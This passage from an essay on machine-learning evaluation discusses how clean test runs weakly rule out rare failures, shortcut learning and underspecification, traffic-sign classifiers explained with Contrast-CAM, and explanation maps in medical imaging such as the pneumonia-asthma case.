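A well-known set of harmful requests for testing chatbots has 520 items. If a model completes that many trials without a failure, and the two rates are 1 percent and 0.5 percent, $\Lambda$ is about 0.07, so the odds of the high rate fall to a fourteenth. If the rates are 0.1 percent and 0.05 percent, $\Lambda$ is 0.77, and she should hardly change her mind. At these lower rates, a single failure in the 520 trials would be stronger evidence than a clean run, since it would multiply the odds by 1.54. An ordinary test can therefore provide good evidence against common failures but very little against rare ones. Kaur calculates that for a failure rate below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean trials would not halve the odds.

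### Failures that an average hides

A model that is wrong on every case of one type, and right on everything else, will score 99 percent if that type makes up 1 percent of inputs. In a test of 1,000 random cases it will make about ten mistakes, but the score alone doesn't show that they are all of one type. In a test of 100 random cases, there is a 37 percent chance that the type won't appear at all. A model's published accuracy can therefore be correct even if the model is always wrong about patients with a rare form of a disease.

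Testers can break the results down by type of case if somebody recorded the types, but small groups give loose bounds on the failure rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, notes that the rule of three also applies within age and gender groups. If a test of 3,000 cases finds no failures and includes 30 cases from one group, it bounds the failure rate near 0.1 percent overall but only near 10 percent for that group. Random sampling would need about 300,000 cases to bound the group's rate near 0.1 percent, while sampling the group directly would need only 3,000.

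### Shortcuts

The coloured squares that revealed the handwritten digits were a shortcut, useful only while their colours matched the digits. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives another example, a set of pictures of stars and moons. A network could tell them apart by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or by position, because stars and moons tended to appear in different places. A standard network learned to use position, but all three rules do well on new pictures from the same source, so that kind of test can't distinguish them.

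Here is an invented medical example. At the home hospital half the patients have pneumonia, and technicians put a small marker on X-rays from the ward where most of the sick patients lie. The marker's presence or absence agrees with the diagnosis in 95 percent of images. Another hospital uses the same marker for an unrelated purpose, and there it agrees with the diagnosis in only 50 percent. One model reads only the marker, and a second reads only the lungs and is right 90 percent of the time at either hospital:

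| Model reads | Accuracy at home hospital | Accuracy at other hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Only the marker | 95% | 50% |
| Only the lungs | 90% | 90% |

The first model does no better than chance at the other hospital, but anyone who chose between the models by a test at home would pick it. Training at home also favors relying on the marker. Suppose a third model could use both the marker and the second model's prediction from the lungs, and that the two err independently. They would disagree on 14 percent of the home images, and the marker would be right in about two-thirds of those. The most accurate rule at home is therefore to follow the marker every time, so the shortcut isn't a mistake by the standard used in training.

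A larger test at the original hospital wouldn't help, since a million more images would only make the 95 percent estimate more precise. A hundred images from the other hospital would expose the problem. Shortcuts are easier to catch than rare failures in this respect, because a small test is enough if the data comes from somewhere the shortcut fails.

RVL-CDIP contains a real shortcut of this kind. Identification codes from the lawsuits appear on 92 percent of the pages, and Larson and Leach trained a classifier on features of the codes alone. It was right 69 percent of the time, compared with about 6 percent for guessing among 16 equally common categories. Removing the codes lowered a leading model's score by 11 points. But when they corrected the labels and also removed the codes and duplicates, the 13 models they retrained scored 0.9 to 2.9 points higher than on the original test, presumably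 because the bad labels had lowered scores more than the other flaws had raised them. Flaws in a test can thus partly cancel out, and nobody can tell from the score how much each contributed.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

In the hospital example, the home data favour the wrong solution. Data may also favour no particular solution. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out cases. When those models behave differently in use, the test can't show whether training has returned one that works well.

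They begin with a standard model of an epidemic, in which early infections grow at a rate of about $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the rate of transmission and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. We can estimate this difference from early case counts, but not $\beta$ and $D$ separately. For example, the growth rate is 0.2 a day if $\beta$ is 0.3 and $D$ is 10, but also if $\beta$ is 0.7 and $D$ is 2. Both versions fit the early counts equally well, but the first predicts that about 30 percent of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts less than 5 percent.

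Neural networks have millions of such numbers. A number called the seed determines the random choices usually made in training, such as the starting values of some parameters. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image network that differed only in the seed. The copies averaged 75.9 percent accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7 percent on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Ten copies of a model for detecting diabetic eye disease also varied more on images from a type of camera absent from their training than on the standard test.

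The effect persists in more recent models. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted a speech-recognition model six times, changing only the random seed. The six versions' error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings from the source of their training data, but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection of speech. The version that did best on the held-out recordings did worst on Common Voice. In another collection, the error rate for Black speakers, the group with the highest rate, varied by 4.68 points. Training on more, and more varied, data reduced these differences on most measures but did not remove them.

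Models with equal average scores can also give the same patient different diagnoses, so the diagnosis can depend on which model the hospital installs. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained sets of 50 medical-imaging models that differed only in some of their random starting values. Within each set, almost all the models were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy. But the share of images they did not all classify the same way ranged from 1.2 percent for a set trained on blood cells to 50 percent for one trained on breast ultrasounds.

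A test result therefore applies only to the trained model that was tested. If engineers retrain the model in the same way on the same data, they need to test it again. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds that researchers need stronger evidence to claim that one medical-imaging method beats another, because some of the difference may come from the random seeds.

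### Further tests, monitoring and inspection

Testing a model at an outside site is the most direct check for shortcuts and distribution shift, but a good result there may not carry over to a third site. If the second hospital had used its markers the same way the first did, the model that read only the marker would have passed there too.

Testers can also build a test for one contract. D'Amour and colleagues describe three ways to do so: compare results across subgroups, change the test cases in a specific way (for example, by using a new camera), or alter one detail of an input and see whether the output changes. They used the third on language models that rate how similar two sentences are. They had the models compare "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and with "a man is walking", and did the same for other jobs. A model that attached no gender to a job should give both pairs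 the same rating. Among models with nearly equal scores on the ordinary test, the correlation between the ratings and the actual share of women in each job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

A targeted test can require far fewer trials than a general one. Kaur imagines a procedure that provokes harmful output from 90 percent of unsafe models but only 10 percent of safe ones. If one attempt produced no harmful output, that result would be as informative as about 4,400 clean trials in the earlier comparison between failure rates of 0.1 and 0.05 percent. But somebody has to suspect a particular fault before designing a test for it.

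Monitoring a model in use can reveal failures on kinds of cases nobody foresaw and changes that began after the tests. But it detects failures only after they happen. Lockfisch and colleagues suggest running several models and referring a case to an expert when too few of them agree. This would catch many of the diagnoses that depend on the choice of model, but not errors that all the models share. For example, 50 models trained at the home hospital might all have learned to read the marker.

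Inspecting a model's reasoning can reveal a shortcut even when nobody suspects one and there is no outside site to test at. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Samek and Müller, 2019) describes a program that won an image-recognition competition and identified some horses by a copyright mark on the photographs. The organisers and participants had overlooked the mark for years. It also appeared in the test pictures, so testing on more pictures from the same source would only have confirmed the program's high score. An explanation map can expose such a shortcut in a single picture.

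Inspection doesn't measure how much a shortcut matters, though. Saifullah and colleagues had already used explanation methods on document classifiers and noticed that the identification codes were often highly relevant. Larson and Leach's test without the codes showed that performance dropped by 11 points. Inspection is also a poor way to find failures that involve no suspicious feature. A model may use the diseased tissue every time and still misclassify one case out of fifty, or every image from a new camera, and maps of the areas it used would still seem sensible. An inspector who examines a few hundred maps will probably not see a failure that occurs once in 10,000 cases.

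The two methods work best in sequence. If a map leads an inspector to suspect that the model relies on the hospital marker, a tester can cover the marker in every image and count how many diagnoses change. The count doesn't depend on whether the map was faithful.

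## Traffic signs, where shape may be enough

The traffic-sign network that AlRegib and Prabhushankar describe was trained on CURE-TSR, a collection of more than two million pictures, each cropped to a single sign. Temel, Kwon and colleagues (*CURE-TSR*, 2017) took the real pictures from video recorded on Belgian streets and generated the others with a game engine. The collection covers 14 kinds of sign: stop, yield, speed limit, no entry, no left turn, no right turn, no overtaking, no stopping, no parking, hump, bicycle, goods vehicles, priority and parking.

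AlRegib and Prabhushankar gave the network a picture of a no-right-turn sign, which is round, and asked why it was "no left" rather than "stop". The explanation map marked the bottom left corner. A person would more likely answer that the sign doesn't have the word STOP. The researchers trace this difference to the dataset. Of its 14 classes, only the stop sign has that sign's outline, so a network can learn to check for a straight side at the bottom left. The round sign has no such side, and this counted against "stop".

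Parts of this account need correcting. The question refers to a "no left" sign, but the picture shows a no-right sign, so this is probably a slip. The paper also calls the stop sign hexagonal, when it is an octagon. Other classes have straight sides too. In Belgium the yield sign is a triangle standing on its point, the hump warning is a triangle resting on its base, and the parking sign is rectangular. A straight side at the lower left is therefore enough to tell a stop sign from a round sign, as the question required, but to tell it from a yield sign the network must also use something else, such as the slope of that side or the upper half of the outline.

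They conclude only that it is "not very clear" whether the two explanations must agree in every application, and they don't claim that the traffic-sign network is fit for use on the road.

### How Contrast-CAM produces the map

*Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues, 2020) introduced Contrast-CAM, the method behind the map. It measures how the network would have to change to give the rival answer. Training uses the gradient of the loss to move the network towards the true label. If a rival class $Q$ replaces that label, the gradient shows how to adjust the network so that it would classify this picture as $Q$. Contrast-CAM uses this gradient, without changing the network, to show what currently separates the two classes.

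For the no-right sign, the procedure has four steps:

1. Run the picture through the network, and record the predicted class $P$ and the coarse grids $A_k$ from the last convolutional stage, the same grids that Grad-CAM uses.
2. Choose "stop" as $Q$ and compute the loss as if "stop" were the correct label.
3. Work backwards from the loss to find how strongly it depends on each cell of each grid, and average the results for each grid into a weight $\alpha_k$.
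4. Combine the weighted grids into a heat map $M$, as Grad-CAM does.

If each grid has $Z$ cells and $A_k(u,v)$ is the value in row $u$ and column $v$, the weights are

$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial J(P,Q)}{\partial A_k(u,v)}$$

The loss here is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to $Q$. Writing $s_i$ for the score of class $i$,

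$$J=-s_Q+\log\sum_i e^{s_i}\approx s_P-s_Q$$

When the predicted class scores far above all the others, the loss is roughly the score for "no right" minus the score for "stop". A grid gets a large positive weight if the pattern it records increases this difference, and the map marks where such patterns occur.

A missing straight side can't produce a pattern in any grid, so the marked corner presumably reflects something that is in the picture, such as the curve of the rim. That the network checks for a straight side is a plausible interpretation of the map. Someone could test it by straightening the rim at the lower left of the picture to see whether the score for "stop" rises, or by painting out the letters in a picture of a real stop sign to see whether the network still recognises it. AlRegib and Prabhushankar report neither test, and their case rests on a single picture.

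The map also covers only one comparison. When Prabhushankar and colleagues compared a no-right sign with a similar-looking class, the map marked the lower part of the arrow. A network can thus use the outline for one comparison and the pictogram for another. It needs the pictogram to tell a no-right sign from a no-left sign, because both have the same outline. When Temel and colleagues added mirrored and upside-down pictures to the training set, recognition got worse by 6.78 percent, which they attribute mainly to the asymmetry of the signs.

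### One edge in a closed set

If the outline already separates stop signs from the other 13 classes, nothing in training penalises a network for ignoring the letters. The outline also stays recognisable at much lower resolutions than the four letters do, and some of the crops in CURE-TSR are only a few pixels wide.

An invented example shows how well a single edge can work. Suppose a car passes 10,000 signs, of which 500 are stop signs, and a detector finds the edge on 99 percent of the stop signs and 0.2 percent of the rest. Now suppose it also passes 300 octagons that are not stop signs, and finds the edge on 99 percent of those:

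| | Number | Edge detected |
|---|---|---|
| Stop signs | 500 | 495 |
| Other signs in the closed set | 9,500 | 19 |
| Other octagons | 300 | 297 |

The edge correctly indicates a stop sign in 495 of 514 cases (about 96 percent) without the extra octagons, but in only 495 of 811 (about 61 percent) with them. The detector hasn't changed, and it still finds 99 percent of the stop signs. A tester who counted only missed stop signs, or who used held-out pictures from the original 14 classes, would not notice the problem.

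The proportions within the closed set matter too. If only 50 of the 10,000 signs were stop signs, the edge would be right about 71 percent of the time, even with no other octagons on the road.

Some octagons don't tell a driver to stop. At American road works, flaggers hold an octagonal paddle with STOP on one face and SLOW on the other. The back of a stop sign for oncoming traffic is also an octagon. A network could learn to reject both if engineers added them to the training data as a new class, since it would then have to use the colour or the lettering to keep the loss low. The rule can also fail on stop signs that aren't octagons. Japan's is a red triangle standing on its point, so a network that had learned the Belgian outlines might well take it for a yield sign.

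### Shape as a cue for drivers

The Institute of Transportation Engineers' *Sign Shapes* explains that traffic engineers intend drivers to get information from a sign's shape, along with its colour, message and placement. In the United States, the Delaware Administrative Code's *Section 2A.09* reserves particular shapes for particular signs, including the octagon for "stop" and the downward-pointing triangle for "yield". A driver can recognise a stop sign by its shape when snow covers the word or when she can't read the language.

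She might still mention the word if someone asked her how she knew. AlRegib and Prabhushankar compare the network's map with the answer they expect a person to give, but they cite no experiment on what drivers use. People's explanations can differ from what actually influenced them, as with the shoppers who denied being influenced by the position of the stockings. So the network's use of the outline is not clearly inhuman. A network that used only the outline would be odd, because a driver who saw an octagon with SLOW on it would read the word and keep going.

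The sign code is also a better reason to accept a model's reliance on the outline than drivers' familiarity with it. Where a code reserves the octagon for stop signs, the law keeps the outline's meaning stable, so relying on it is not a shortcut. The hospital marker in the earlier example predicted pneumonia only because of the habits of one hospital's technicians, and nobody was required to preserve that link.

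But few signs have a unique shape. *Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) presents a model that defines each sign by its colour, shape, symbol and text. It defines the warnings for left and right curves as red triangles that differ only in the arrow. Shapes also mean different things in different countries. American codes use the circle mainly for advance warnings of railway crossings, while European countries use it for prohibitions.

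Security research also gives mixed evidence on whether sign-recognition systems use cues similar to those humans use. Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues (2019) concluded in *MobilBye* that a commercial dashboard system relied on a sign's shape and not its colour. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) note that sign-recognition models learn different features from those human vision uses.

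### Networks that use the pictogram

When many signs share an outline, a network has to use what is inside it to tell them apart. Maletzky, Thumfart and Wruß (2021), in *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany*, studied 24 classes: 18 round prohibitions and 6 triangular warnings, with no stop sign. All classes were equally common, so guessing from the outline alone would be right one time in twelve.

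They compared three sets of pictograms: the current Austrian and German sets, and a proposed Austrian set intended to be easier for people to read. They inserted each pictogram into photographs of real signs on Austrian highways, added noise, blur, rain or other damage, and lowered the resolution. All three sets received identical damage, so any difference in the results had to come from the pictograms. They made 756,000 pictures and trained 108 models, each on one set of pictograms.

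To find out which features the models used, the researchers applied layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a decision back through the network layer by layer to the pixels. The resulting maps mostly highlighted the pictograms and only sometimes the border.

A network uses whatever separates the classes it has to tell apart, which explains both this result and the apparently contradictory stop-sign case. In this study, the outline seldom separated the classes. One exception was the pair of signs that prohibit bicycles and warn of a cyclist crossing. Both show a bicycle, the first in a circle and the second in a triangle, and for these signs the maps did give weight to the outline.

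The models were very accurate on the pictograms they had learned from and much less accurate on the others. These are the results for the architecture that Maletzky and colleagues discuss in most detail, with training on all levels of damage:

| Trained on | Accuracy on the same set | Accuracy on other sets |
|---|---|---|
| Current Austrian | 98.9% | 83.9% (German), 80.2% (proposed Austrian) |
| Current German | 98.9% | 82.0% (current Austrian), 77.4% (proposed Austrian) |
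| Proposed Austrian | 98.7% | 75.3% (German) |

A few classes caused much of the loss. The models trained on German signs correctly classified 82 percent of the current Austrian signs overall, but only 1.13 percent of those that prohibit trucks with trailers. They often mistook these for signs that prohibit all trucks. The German pictogram shows the whole truck, while the Austrian one shows only a small part of it, and the front of the truck had considerable weight in the maps. That may explain the failure, though Maletzky and colleagues say further experiments are needed to confirm it.

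Some models also used less of a pictogram than a person might expect. The Austrian sign warning of wrong-way drivers shows a car at the top, an arrow, and two cars at the bottom. The maps gave no weight to the top car and almost none to the arrow, because the two lower cars were enough to distinguish this sign from the other 23. On the current Austrian sign for a pedestrian crossing, the models used the walking figure but not the thin stripes. Models trained on the other two sets, where the stripes are bolder, relied on them heavily.

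Maletzky and colleagues concluded that these models used the right part of the picture and not some accident of the background, so an inspector who checked where the models found their evidence would have approved of them. Yet accuracy dropped by about 15 to 23 points on signs that the researchers thought a driver from the neighbouring country would understand immediately, though they didn't test any drivers. The models looked where a person would but used different features. The stop-sign network's feature is likely to work better in other countries, even though a person might not mention it, because it stays the same wherever the octagon is reserved for stop signs.

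The experiment exaggerates the problem for real cars because it used deliberately difficult pictures and models trained on a single design. Companies can train on many designs at once, as Maletzky and colleagues recommend.

### More countries and more complicated signs

Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) tried something similar on a much larger scale in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*. They combined existing collections from around the world into a dataset of more than a million pictures in 454 classes. In each of nine tests, they held out a collection from one country and removed all other pictures from the same region before training. In a tenth test, they held out a worldwide collection.

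The 19 models tested averaged between 87.6 and 93.5 percent on the held-out collections, compared with 91.6 to 95.3 percent on an ordinary test. Each model lost about 2 to 5 points, far less than in the Austrian and German experiment. The comparison is loose because the pictures and classes differ, but it suggests that variety in training removes much of the problem. The best model, CLIP, had an additional advantage because it had already learned to match pictures with text on a huge collection that may have included signs from the held-out regions.

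Rare and distant signs remained harder. Accuracy ranged from 80.9 to 92.9 percent on classes with fewer than 40 test pictures, and from 83.3 to 93.1 percent on crops smaller than 30 by 30 pixels.

Zhao and colleagues also made Grad-CAM maps for some example signs. The maps for three strong conventional networks consistently marked the digits, shapes and symbols, while those for two smaller networks, ShuffleNetV2 and MobileViT, often marked incomplete or peripheral regions. Choosing the networks with sensible maps would have meant choosing the more accurate ones, but only by a small margin. They scored 89.8 to 90.9 percent on the held-out collections, against 88.6 and 89.3 percent for the smaller two, and nobody could have judged the size of that difference from the maps. This evidence is weak because it comes from a handful of examples and the networks differ in other ways.

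All these tests use pictures of single signs, but a board above a junction may combine several arrows, place names, a distance and a ban on U-turns from one lane. Wang, Lin and Zhao (2026) consider existing classifiers successful on simple signs such as "stop", but show in *SignReasoner* that large models from 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, misread some of these boards. The models miscounted or misidentified arrows, or connected the U-turn ban to the wrong lane.

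No fixed list can include every such board in advance, so a model can't recognise one by a single distinctive edge. Wang and colleagues instead train a model to describe the board and then break it down into directions, lanes, notices and construction warnings. Training on only 726 examples improved several models' performance. The method resembles the way a person reads a board, and it works because the parts are familiar even when the combination is new.

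### Whether reading signs is low-stakes

Researchers in the field treat misread traffic signs as a safety problem, although AlRegib and Prabhushankar contrast the traffic-sign case with safety-critical medicine. Prabhushankar and colleagues had earlier recommended contrastive explanations for sign-recognition systems because such explanations could help people analyse decisions after accidents. Maletzky and colleagues consider correct recognition essential for avoiding potentially fatal accidents, whether a car displays the sign to the driver or uses it to control the speed. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023) classes sign recognition as a safety component even when it only displays a sign that the driver might have overlooked.

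The consequences of an error depend greatly on what the car does with the result. Suppose a network misses 1 in 100 stop signs. If the car relies on the network to stop, each miss could send it into a junction without braking. If the network only supplies a dashboard display, the driver also has to miss the sign before the car runs it. If she misses 1 in 200 and her errors are independent of the network's, both will miss 1 in 20,000. In practice the errors won't be fully independent, because fog or a branch can hide a sign from both, and a driver used to the display may pay less attention to the road.

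False alarms also matter more when a car brakes by itself than when it only shows signs to the driver. In the example with the extra octagons, 316 of the 811 detections were wrong. On a dashboard, these would be a nuisance and might lead the driver to ignore the display. A car that brakes by itself would stop 316 times for no reason, perhaps with another car close behind. A second source of information, such as a map, could prevent some of these errors. Temel and colleagues note that a car depends less on robust sign recognition if it already knows the types and locations of the signs.

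European law judges the reading of speed limits mainly by performance. The EU's General Safety Regulation of 2019 requires new cars to have intelligent speed assistance, which alerts drivers who exceed the limit. The regulation lets the system get the limit from road signs, electronic maps or other signals, and calls for performance targets that minimise errors under real driving conditions. It doesn't require a camera to recognise a sign by the features a driver would use. But it also limits the harm an error can do by requiring that drivers be able to exceed the suggested speed and switch the system off.

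Accuracy that is good enough for such a system may be too low for a car that acts alone. If 100,000 self-driving cars each passed ten stop signs a day with a network that recognised 99 percent of them, they would miss 10,000 stop signs every day.

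## Why medicine is said to need reasoning that clinicians recognise

AlRegib and Prabhushankar used Grad-CAM and a related method, Causal-CAM, to make explanation maps for the COVID-19 scan that a network classified correctly. Neither map highlights the diseased region, which a red circle marks on the scan.

They then scored the maps in a standard way. A program multiplies the scan by the map, so that mainly the highlighted parts remain visible, and runs the result through the network. If the network still detects the disease, the map scores well for having highlighted what the network used. The network classified both masked scans correctly but with more confidence for the Causal-CAM version, so Causal-CAM scored higher even though it too had not highlighted the disease. AlRegib and Prabhushankar conclude that the network had learned to classify correctly from the wrong features, and that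 the scores did not reflect this.

The scores did not fail, because they test a map's faithfulness, not its alignment. The result strengthens the worry. If the network could recognise COVID mostly from areas outside the circle, the maps were probably right and the network was relying on something there. That may have been a shortcut or a real sign of disease that the circle left out. A single scan can't show which it was, or how often the network is right.

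AlRegib and Prabhushankar say that someone must analyse such discrepancies in medicine, but give little argument for it. Other writers argue that unfamiliar reasoning may be a sign of error, that clinicians have to combine a model's output with other facts, that an expert adviser owes a justification, and that doctors and patients need reasons they can contest. Some of these arguments require more of a model than others.

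### Unfamiliar reasoning as a warning

A model that relies on something no clinician would use may have found a shortcut. Inspecting its reasoning can reveal shortcuts that more tests at the same hospital would miss. The evidence comes mainly from chest X-rays. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. About 34 percent of the Mount Sinai images counted as positive for pneumonia, compared with about 1 percent of the others. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the chance that the model scores a random image with pneumonia higher than a random image without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

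A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images together reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. Most of this difference arose because the first score was inflated. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, using only the source of each image, gives an AUC of 0.861. The network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone, so it performed about as well on Indiana's X-rays as on those from the hospitals it was trained on. But a hospital that bought it expecting an AUC of 0.931 would have got worse performance.

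Another network, trained to identify the source of an image, was right about more than 99.9 percent of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. It used the metal tokens that technicians place on patients to mark left or right, but covering them would not have removed the shortcut. When the researchers divided each NIH image into 49 squares, an average of 36 squares were each enough to identify the source with at least 95 percent confidence.

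To find out whether networks exploit such differences, Zech and colleagues put together training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each source. Five percent of the patients in every set had pneumonia, but the researchers varied how the cases were divided:

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
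| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The network did better on images from the hospitals it was trained on when an image's source more strongly predicted pneumonia. Indiana supplied only 39 images with pneumonia, so the last column is imprecise, but chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between the two scores in the unbalanced sets.

Early in the pandemic, several groups trained networks to detect COVID-19 on X-rays, using positive and negative images from different places. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) reproduced this approach with 408 positive images from publications and websites and about 112,000 negative ones from the NIH, so any consistent difference between the two sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. The networks lost half their predictive performance when tested on X-rays from the Valencia region of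 Spain.

Explanation maps suggested why, since they sometimes highlighted the lungs but also highlighted the left-right markers, the edges of the image and the outline of the heart. DeGrave and colleagues tested whether the networks relied on the markers by swapping them between a positive and a negative image. This changed the networks' predictions more than swapping random patches of the same size did. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of an image also raised the predicted odds of COVID, which suggests that the networks used how patients were positioned.

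Testing at another hospital will not catch every shortcut, because some work there too. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex in both collections. If more men than women had COVID in both, a network could do well on outside images partly by recognising men. Zech and colleagues describe a shortcut that might work everywhere. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so many X-rays of collapsed lungs show one. A network that relied on tubes could score well at many hospitals and still miss emergency patients who had not yet received one. A clinician who saw a map centred on the tube would spot the problem.

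These studies are several years old. Both used a network with about seven million parameters, which is small by current standards, and neither shows how often today's medical models take shortcuts. But the shortcuts came from the data, and DeGrave and colleagues found the same loss of performance with simpler models. Harm to patients seems to have been limited. Imaging Technology News reported that at least one of the faulty models, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, possibly only for research, and DeGrave thought clinical use of such models was rare or nonexistent.

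Inspecting a model's reasoning can give false reassurance or a false alarm. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) cites one study in which explanations looked reassuring even for untrained models, and another suggesting that explanations may not reveal a shortcut. An odd-looking feature may also be a real sign of disease that clinicians have not learned to use, and a hospital that rejected every model with unfamiliar reasoning would lose such signs. Unfamiliar reasoning is therefore a reason to run a further test, such as swapping the markers, and to judge the model by the result. The safety argument is about warning of errors, so if tests show that a warning was false, it gives no further reason to make the model reason like a clinician.

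### Pneumonia and asthma

A model can also go wrong with a feature that clinicians would expect it to use. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) describe the best-known case in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. In the mid-1990s, a multi-institution project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Neural networks did best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one set of patients, against 0.77 for logistic regression. Logistic regression is a simpler method that adds up the features, each multiplied by a fixed weight.

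The project also tried a less accurate program that produced readable rules. According to one of these rules, pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Without hospital care their risk would have been much higher, but a program that used this rule to decide admissions would have kept them at home.

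Suppose 5 percent of asthma patients die with intensive care and 25 percent without it, while 11 percent of other patients die. A model that predicts 5 percent for asthma patients will be accurate on both the original and held-out records, because the asthma patients in both had intensive care. But if a hospital relies on the model to send 100 asthma patients home, about 20 more of them will die than would have with intensive care.

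The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowers risk. They could have fixed this, for example by removing the asthma feature and retraining, but they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. Perhaps pregnant women also received aggressive treatment and so appeared to be at low risk. The researchers went ahead with logistic regression instead. That model had learned the same pattern about asthma, but they could see the weight and change it.

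Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a model on one of the project's datasets that was both accurate and readable. If $p$ is the probability of death, the model computes

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{i\neq j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

Here $\beta_0$ is a baseline, and each $f_j$ is a curve that shows how much one feature, such as age, raises or lowers the risk. The terms $f_{ij}$ do the same for a few pairs of features. The data covered 14,199 patients, about 11 percent of whom had died, with 46 features for each. On held-out patients, the model was slightly more accurate (AUC 0.858) than logistic regression (0.843) and random forests (0.846), a method whose results are much harder to read.

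Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that patients with these other two conditions also got earlier or more aggressive care. An expert can correct the asthma term by setting it to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. This would make the model safer for deciding admissions but would probably lower its score on held-out records, because the asthma patients in those records did die less often.

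In a 2017 talk, Caruana said that a model isn't safe to use on patients unless a human expert can understand and edit it, even if it has learned from a million patients and reaches an AUC of 0.95.

The philosopher Alex John London, who thinks that tested accuracy should usually count for more than explanation in medicine, draws a different lesson. In his view, the model correctly predicted who dies under normal care and was wrong only when used to predict who would die without that care. The records were a poor guide to the latter for many patients, not just those with asthma, because they left out treatments that affected everyone's outcome. With fuller information about treatment, London argues, even a simple model would have learned that asthma is dangerous without intensive care. He proposes working out which decisions the data can support, testing the model on those decisions and restricting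 it to them. A model of risk under normal care could still help find groups of patients who might need more care than they now get. He also warns that people may mistake a plausible association in a readable model for a cause and act on it.

London seems right about the source of the error, and his point shows a weakness in repairing models by hand. Experts correct curves that look wrong, but treatment may also have distorted curves that look right. Caruana and colleagues noticed that the predicted risk jumps at about age 86, and wondered whether doctors treat the oldest patients differently. If so, the curve mixes the effect of age with the effect of care, even though most readers would expect risk to rise with age. Caruana and colleagues warn against reading the curves as causes.

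But London's remedy works only if somebody notices that the data don't fit the decision, and people noticed in this project because they could read the rule. A trial might also have revealed the problem, but only after putting some asthma patients at risk. So the case is a good argument for examining a readable model before anyone uses an opaque one trained on the same data, but not for human-like reasoning. Clinicians also take asthma into account, so checking that the model used the same features as they do would have found nothing wrong. People spotted the problem from the direction of asthma's effect, which a heat map or a list of important features may not show.

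### Combining the output with other facts

A model usually has only part of the evidence. As Zech and colleagues point out, an X-ray can't establish pneumonia by itself, because the diagnosis also depends on the patient's symptoms. The clinician has to combine the two, so she needs to know what the model has already taken into account.

Suppose technicians use a portable scanner for patients who are too ill to leave the ward, and a model has learned that portable images show pneumonia more often. The model puts one such patient's probability of pneumonia at 50 percent, or odds of 1 to 1. The clinician knows that the patient is too ill to leave the ward, which in her experience triples the odds, so she raises the estimate to 3 to 1, or 75 percent. But the model's estimate already reflects the severity of the illness, so the right answer is still 50 percent.

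A similar difficulty arises when the clinician and the model disagree. If the clinician doesn't know the basis of the model's answer, she can't tell whether it reflects something she missed or leaves out something she saw. The philosopher Maya Krishnan calls this the reconciliation problem.

Researchers disagree about whether an approximate explanation is enough. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that a completely faithful explanation would be equal to the model, which would make the model unnecessary. Critics infer that explanations added afterwards offer only an illusion of understanding. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring reply that scientists learn a lot from simplified models that are literally false, and that doctors rely on explanations from colleagues that don't match how those colleagues reached their judgements. They also cite a study by Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists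 looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the system added a heat map to its answer. Experts who saw such maps were more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

This is a good reply for joint decisions, since a clinician who wants to decide better can judge an explanation by whether it helps her do so. But the results vary, and the same paper mentions studies in which explanations made people and machines do worse together, or made people more inclined to accept the machine's answer unchecked. The paper also acknowledges that an explanation that helps on average may still be poor at exposing shortcuts.

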